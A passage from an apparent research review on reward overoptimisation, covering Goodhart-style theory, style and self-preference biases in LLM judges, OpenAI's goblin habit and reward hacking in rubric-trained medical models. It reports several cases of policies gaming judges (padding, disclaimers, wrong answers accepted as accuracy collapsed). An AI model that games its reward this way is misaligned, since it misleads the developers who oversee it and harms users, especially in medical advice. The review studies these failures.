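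They also proved that a KL penalty gives no protection when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy writes ordinary answers 999 times out of 1,000, and once writes an answer that earns 10,000 points by mistake. Its average reward rises by about 10, but its KL divergence from the original policy hardly changes, because almost all its answers are the same as before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

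In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked whether a judge's scores still correlate with quality among the top-scoring outputs. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, the correlation weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, the correlation can turn negative, in which case pushing the score higher lowers quality. For such errors, their analysis suggests that a judge whose scores correlate 0.99 with quality is safe for picking the top 14% of outputs but not a smaller share. Picking the top 1%, which is about what best-of-100 does, would need a correlation of 0.99995.

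To investigate whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open models, and 16,000 chatbot outputs with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. A search for strings with extremely high scores found nothing worth exploiting. They therefore suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues saw happened because a proxy's errors depend on quality, rather than because they are heavy-tailed. The features that a proxy over-rewards may make an answer worse, as when padding raises the score but makes the answer tedious to read. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

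A judge can give its highest scores to mediocre answers even when its errors average out to zero. Kwa and colleagues describe such a judge, which is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but erratic about mediocre ones.

### A geometric account for reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the true reward can decline even without random error. They studied small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. They optimised policies for proxy rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

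Their explanation treats a policy as a point in space whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. By analogy, someone in a room wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points east-north-east. At first every step also leads a little north. Then the person reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. To get further in the compass's direction, they must slide along the wall to the south-east, which takes them back south.

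Two rewards that agree fairly well at first can diverge once the policy reaches the limits of what is possible. Karwowski and colleagues used this idea to design an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. However, the developer must know a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and nobody has a direct way to measure that angle for human preferences.

### Tests on newer judges

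Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a developer could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

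In their theoretical model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore gain at most the expected quality of the best of 2M draws, which is no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. A limit K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at √(2K). The lower cap applies, so the largest useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the developer risks overoptimisation.

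The formula explained 99% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy, though plain log M fit almost as well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with policies that go through training, to future work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied LLM judges that they fine-tuned to choose between two short stories. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. Bigger judges generally trained better policies here too, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size may not carry over. With judges that reasoned before answering, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130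 of training and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two results do not directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL divergence, not steps.

The initial rise is not guaranteed either. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems, with LLM judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured accuracy by checking the final number, which avoids using one model to check another. In 12 pairings of judge and policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judge accepted a growing share of answers to those problems wherever Wang recorded its verdicts. Under one of the weaker judges, a policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% by the end of training, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Under the strongest judge,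 accuracy held steady.

One accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A control run with the correct answers as the reward did improve the larger policy, by 5 points, so the judges were the problem in that case. For the smaller policy, even correct rewards made no detectable difference. By the end of training, more accurate judges accepted wrong solutions less often.

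### Whether benchmarks predict the result of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose correct ranking is known. Wang's result suggests that this accuracy matters, but that how much it matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model would do in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the result also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. This difference makes sense if the benchmark mostly measures the judge on ordinary answers, because best-of-n chooses among such answers, while reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them.

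*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better chatbot, and that the reward model's particular vulnerabilities mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) took two LLM judges with similar results on three benchmarks and used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, one policy's scores kept improving while the other's collapsed.

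Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. On pairs of human-written stories, their reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training the judge. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time than it did after further training, when it agreed 82.3% of the time.

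The reference judge was a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured the same kinds of stories as the judges that did better. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the winning policy began with the same line. The reference judge still rated them highly, and the researchers did not ask people to read them.

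## Judges that favour style over substance

When a judge gives high marks to many stories with the same opening line, it may be rewarding that line or something else the stories have in common. Collecting more scores won't show which, because features of ordinary text often occur together. Answers with headings and bullet points, for example, also tend to be long. Researchers therefore prepare two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature and see which one the judge picks. If they also ask people to choose, they can tell whether people share the judge's preference.

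### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared judges with people using plain answers and altered versions of them. In one example, a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, the plain answer names three benefits in a sentence and the altered answer gives the same three as a numbered list. Other alterations pad the answer, replace everyday terms with jargon, flatter the user for asking, or swap a few specific claims for many vague ones.

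An LLM usually does the rewriting, and it often changes more than the researchers want. *VoirDire* (2026) gives an example in which a plain explanation of night and day gains a title, bold type and pictures of the sun. Such rewrites can also rephrase or lengthen the answer, so a judge that prefers the decorated version may be responding to the extra words. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by having an LLM turn a plain answer into a list, then turn the list back into plain prose. They compared the list with the new prose instead of the original, so that both would contain any polish the LLM added.

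The order of the answers can also sway a judge. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time, while people did so almost exactly half the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no such effect in five other judges, but its test compared two identical answers and allowed ties. Showing the judge every pair in both orders guards against this bias.

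Researchers disagree about what to compare the judge's choices with. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the usual convention. If s is the judge's score for an input x, and T is a change that preserves the answer's facts and logic, an unbiased judge satisfies

E[ s(T(x)) ] = E[ s(x) ]

By this definition, any systematic change in score after a change of format is bias. This makes sense for answer order, which no reader cares about, but many readers find lists easier to follow, and a judge that represents them should reflect that. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the human rate as the baseline. If people choose the list 85% of the time, a judge that does the same has no excess preference for lists. A judge that chooses it 50% of the time undervalues lists by 35 percentage points, although it looks neutral.

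### Judges and people on the same pairs

For each of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a specific answer is more useful. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

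The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of those pairs. Under the usual convention, the models' preference would still count as an extreme bias.

Even that low figure needs some care, because a judge and a group of people can choose lists equally often without choosing them on the same pairs. If each chose the list 89.5% of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19%, of pairs. Most of the agreement on lists could therefore come from both sides nearly always choosing the list, rather than from a shared sense of when a list is suitable. With flattery, the reward models chose the flattering answer less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

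The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from their training labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the altered pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had turned a slight preference in the labels into a strong one, much as the 2020 reward model exaggerated raters' preference for longer summaries.

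Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove these biases through training. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. A reward model trained on these pairs learns, for example, that padding a worse answer doesn't make it the better one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

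Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been over-rewarding either feature, so the extra training made them favour both less often than humans do. A developer who took zero as the baseline would have counted the weaker preference for lists as a success.

### Markdown and padding

Soumik tested five judges on markdown formatting and added length, both common in chatbot answers. In 50 pairs, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. In another 50, one version expanded on the other, averaging 178 words against 64. The score for each feature is the share of verdicts for the version with more of it, minus the share for the other version. It runs from −1 to 1, and ties count towards neither side.

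| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To find out whether markdown makes answers easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the markdown pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, which would be +0.14 on the table's scale. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%.

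This human preference check is very small. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. With 60 verdicts, the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, though most of the judges are still well above that range. A third volunteer chose whichever answer came first in all 30 pairs. Because Soumik had randomised the order, this produced 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose, which would have looked like a balanced opinion if nobody had checked the raw responses.

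The judges' preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions. In creative writing it had no net preference, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical answer than in a story, so some of this preference may be justified. Thirty pairs are too few to compare human and judge preferences within each subject.

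The judges did not all lean the same way on length, because they treated padding differently. All of them could recognise a more complete answer. When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, and warns that a judge's overall accuracy against human preferences can hide such biases.

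In Soumik's tests, a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, run in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on a standard benchmark by 11.5 percentage points. The same prompt moved the model's score on the padded pairs from −0.12 to +0.14, which means it now leaned towards longer answers. A developer who looked only at agreement would have adopted the prompt without knowing about this shift. Soumik didn't ask people to judge the padded pairs, so it is unclear whether the shift brought the judge closer to human preferences or took it further away.

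### Deriving the features from human judgments

All these researchers decided in advance which features to test. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a longer list of twelve biases and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. But any list made in advance will miss biases that nobody has thought of.

*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from people's judgments instead. Its method, HUB-J, has three steps:

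1. Gather cases in which an LLM judge and people chose different answers, and search them for describable features that account for the judge's choices.
2. Take cases in which the judge and people agreed, alter one of those features, and record how often the judge reverses its verdict.
3. Use regression to estimate how much each feature moves the judge, and remove that amount from its verdicts. The judge itself needs no retraining.

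The second step uses cases where the judge and people picked the same answer, so a reversal means the judge now disagrees with people.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the main figures from the version of 24 November 2026. The researchers worked from 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch between people and judges, which they found in five public datasets. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict 28.6% of the time on average. The mean reversal rate was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. (The article's summary gives 28.6% as the mean over all five features, but the five figures average about 16%.)

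GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites. In separate tests on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed the verdict 36.6% of the time. This can be consistent with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o was almost neutral about length, because a judge that switches towards the longer answer as often as towards the shorter one would have a high reversal rate and a length score near zero. The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the features caused.

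A reversal rate counts only how often the judge changes its choice. The people in these datasets had chosen between the original answers, and some of them might have switched too if they had seen one rewritten as a list. Given how much people liked lists in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, part of GPT-4o's 39.4% reversal rate could be a reasonable response to a clearer answer. The method uses people to find the suspect features, but the size of the bias still depends on how people react to the rewritten answers.

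### When people want the feature

Judges can also give too little weight to presentation. *DSArena* (2026) had people and three LLM judges compare reports by AI data scientists, and examined 500 of the comparisons in detail. People leaned more strongly than the judges towards reports with more figures and pages, while the judges gave more weight to statistical justification. Their rankings of the AI systems had only a weak to moderate correlation. Making these judges less sensitive to presentation would have moved them further from human preferences.

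It is less clear whether a developer should want the judge to match people here. As with the invented answers about rice, people may choose what looks better over what they need. For example, a reader who likes a report for its charts may not have checked its statistics.

Human checks don't always confirm a suspected bias. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used LLM judges to label corrections of ungrammatical sentences, and the researchers wondered whether the judges chose corrections that rewrote the whole sentence too often. Where people reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while the judges preferred it 66.7% of the time. People also agreed with seven of the eight verdicts in which the judges chose a rewrite. These results show no sign of a bias towards rewrites, but the numbers imply only a dozen pairs, too few to rule out a modest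 one.

Human preferences are harder to use as a baseline when people disagree with one another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. An LLM judge that had agreed well with people on earlier stories preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time. People preferred it 55.2% of the time, but individual readers differed widely. The stories differed in many ways, so the experiment doesn't identify which feature led to the judge's preference.

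Part of a gap like this can arise because the judge must name a single winner. If 55% of readers prefer one kind of story in every pair, a judge will agree with readers most often by choosing that kind 100% of the time, since it is the best available guess for each pair. This would still be harmful in training, because a policy rewarded by such a judge would learn to write only that kind of story, and 45% of readers would prefer the other.

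Developers face the same question of baseline when they correct scores for length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points to the best-known correction, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Length-controlled scoring leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results afterwards, much as the researchers adjusted for length in the 2020 work on summaries. In simplified form, the regression on the judge's verdicts is:

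log odds that the new model wins = a + b × (difference in length)

Converting a into a win rate gives the result at equal length.

Suppose an automated judge prefers a new chatbot in 62% of comparisons, which is a log odds of 0.49, and the chatbot's extra length accounts for 0.30 of this. Removing the whole length effect leaves 0.19, a win rate of 55%. But if the developer also asks people to judge, and finds that the same extra length adds 0.10 to the log odds, only 0.20 of the effect is the judge's excess. Removing only that excess leaves 0.29, a win rate of 57%. The usual correction treats people's preference for the longer answers as zero, so it slightly underrates a chatbot whose answers are longer because they contain more that people want.

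### Judges that grade their own model's answers

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges includes this risk. This bias is harder to test with controlled comparisons, because researchers can't change who wrote an answer while keeping the answer the same. When a strong model picks its own answers, those answers may in fact be better.

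Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by looking for answers of equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average grades differed by 0.25 or less. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

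Each model then judged pairs that contained its own answer, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which is how often the model chose a designated answer both times in pairs written entirely by other models.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others' answers, and three were close to neutral. Even among the 13 models that could reliably pick the better of two answers of very different quality, six favoured their own answers, four favoured the others' and three were roughly neutral.

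Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove the effects of both answer order and general style preferences, but it probably can't remove the effects of style. It includes each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a preference for one style raises the count in one direction and lowers it in the other. A judge that prefers bullet points, and whose own model uses many of them, would still appear to favour itself. Whether the judge favours its own answers or just their style may not matter much to a developer who is ranking models, since the judge's own model gains an unfair advantage either way. But it does affect the remedy, because hiding which model wrote each answer would not remove a bias towards style.

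The baseline also doesn't record which of two "equal" answers people prefer. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately picked close cases. But nobody asked people to choose between answers in the same group. If people also tend to prefer LongCat's answers, some of its apparent self-preference reflects a real strength in those answers that GPT-5 and Gemini didn't detect.

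Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in four of the most biased models when the judge chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight recent models rank one another's answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This measure uses the other judges as its baseline rather than pairs of equal quality, and it too would count a shared style as self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little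 or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet objectively checkable instructions, a task that leaves less room for taste.

A developer can avoid self-preference by using a judge from another company, but this won't remove preferences that most judges share. "Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis" found that three LLM judges from different companies agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people only about 70%.

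### ChatGPT's goblins

In the experiments so far, researchers set out to find a judge's preferences. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company discovered one through its effects on a product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

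Staff and users noticed GPT-5.4 mentioning creatures much more often, and OpenAI looked at where these mentions appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

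The playful instructions could explain some of this, but not why the numbers kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare how each reward signal had scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

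This comparison controls for less than one between rewritten answers, because two outputs for the same task can differ in many ways. Those with goblins may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing each goblin with another image and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the reward favoured the goblins or the playfulness. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was.

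OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To see whether the habit had spread, the company tracked mentions during training with and without those instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Every personality uses the same weights, so a habit learned through reinforcement learning under one set of instructions can appear under others. OpenAI also reuses some outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later models to imitate. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

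People noticed the goblins before any evaluation flagged them. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater comparing two answers might well have preferred the one that contained it. The habit became irritating through repetition, which people notice only by reading many answers from the same model. A human preference check on separate pairs could therefore have missed it, but counting unusual words across a large sample of outputs would have caught it.

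OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately spotted the goblins. For that model, OpenAI had to resort to a written instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that Codex must never mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

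## Medical and science models trained on rubric scores

OpenAI had to infer from ChatGPT's outputs what its "Nerdy" reward favoured. A rubric, by contrast, lists what earns credit, so when people dislike a high-scoring answer, a developer can check whether the judge misapplied a criterion or the rubric left one out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in models they trained to answer medical and science questions. A better judge misapplied the criteria far less often. But even with that judge, training produced answers that scored higher on the rubric and lower when the same kind of judge assessed them without the rubric.

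### From criteria to a reward

For each criterion, the judge returns g = 1 if the answer meets it and g = 0 if not. With w as the criterion's weight, the reward is:

reward = [ Σ w·g (positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative weights) ] / Σ |w| (all weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives +5 for the correct dose, +3 for a list of side effects and −4 for containing a false claim. An answer that makes no false claim earns those 4 points, so the maximum is 12. Answer A gives the correct dose and lists the side effects but makes a false claim. It earns 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 0.67. Answer B gives the correct dose, omits the side effects and makes no false claim. It earns 5 + 4 = 9 points and scores 0.75.

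If the rubric's author deletes the negative criterion, A scores 8/8 = 1.0 and B scores 5/8 = 0.63. The ranking reverses, even though the judge applies every remaining criterion correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection with LLM-written criteria. Every criterion in this training data had a positive weight. Such rubrics can still discourage errors, for instance by rewarding an answer that contains no incorrect medical statements, but these criteria carried little weight.

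Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Besides the right age range, its 16 criteria require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria call for a short, focused answer, but nearly all the others reward adding something.

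### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini to provide the reward in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping all other settings the same. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the same answers with the same rubrics. These reference judges had no part in the training, so a gap between their scores and the training judge's points to a difference in how the judges applied the criteria.

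On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. It is much cheaper to run.

To see what training was teaching the policy, the researchers tested it on 300 new questions per subject every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous test and now credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

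exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three reference judges reject the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. Some new credits would be wrong even if the policy did not exploit the judge, because any imperfect judge makes mistakes on new answers. A rise in the rate is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its starting level.

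With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed steeply, but the reference score gained much less. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies two and four times as large, trained on medicine with the weak judge, started at about the same exploitation rate as the small one, and their rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

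HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, showed a similar difference. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy trained by the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores it lists imply 19%. The policy trained by the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Even the policy trained by the weak judge ended above its starting score on this benchmark, so the main problem was training for too long.

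### How judges misapplied the criteria

Over the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three reference judges rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error.

For example, suppose a criterion for the earlier question about leftover rice requires the answer to explain that bacteria can leave a toxin in rice and that frying doesn't destroy it.

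- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer mentions the toxin but not that it survives frying, and the judge gives full credit.
- **Treating something implied as if it were stated (34.6%).** The answer warns that old rice can make people ill, and the judge infers the explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses bacteria in food generally, and the judge accepts this as close enough.

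The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than weaknesses of a particular model. Some of the similarity could also come from the analysis, since the same two models described and sorted all the errors.

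### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with the strong judge, where grading errors were less of a problem. The three reference judges compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither method produced a tie, they chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

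In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

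The judges had detailed instructions for these comparisons but no rubric. They were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they rated. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they were the researchers' choice and count against the long answers that rubric training produces.

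A different prompt can greatly change the result. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained models with the same original model. One of the trained models won 20.7% of its medical comparisons under the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, but 88.6% under another published prompt. The second test left out ordinary rubric training, so it is unclear whether the reversal seen under the first prompt would also appear under the second.

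The results also depend on the choice of judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a different small model, Qwen3-4B, and two other judges. In medicine, the two judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided. In science, one judge preferred it 1% of the time and the other 90%. The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is therefore stronger for medicine than for science.

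### Why a rubric can reward longer, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues used an LLM to classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer.

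The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met. This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

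The link between the rubrics' weights and the worse answers is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rubrics with a different balance, and they name this as a next step.

"Scoring Higher, Answering Worse" tests the incentive more directly. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion forbade it.

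The researchers then trained the model three times with different random seeds. Its average score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which are specific to each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. When asked about a baby with a fever, a trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

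### Warning signs during training

Running three frontier judges at every test is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs only the policy itself, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

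gap = average per token of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric) ]

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

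This signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the reference judges preferred the original model's answers when they judged without a rubric.

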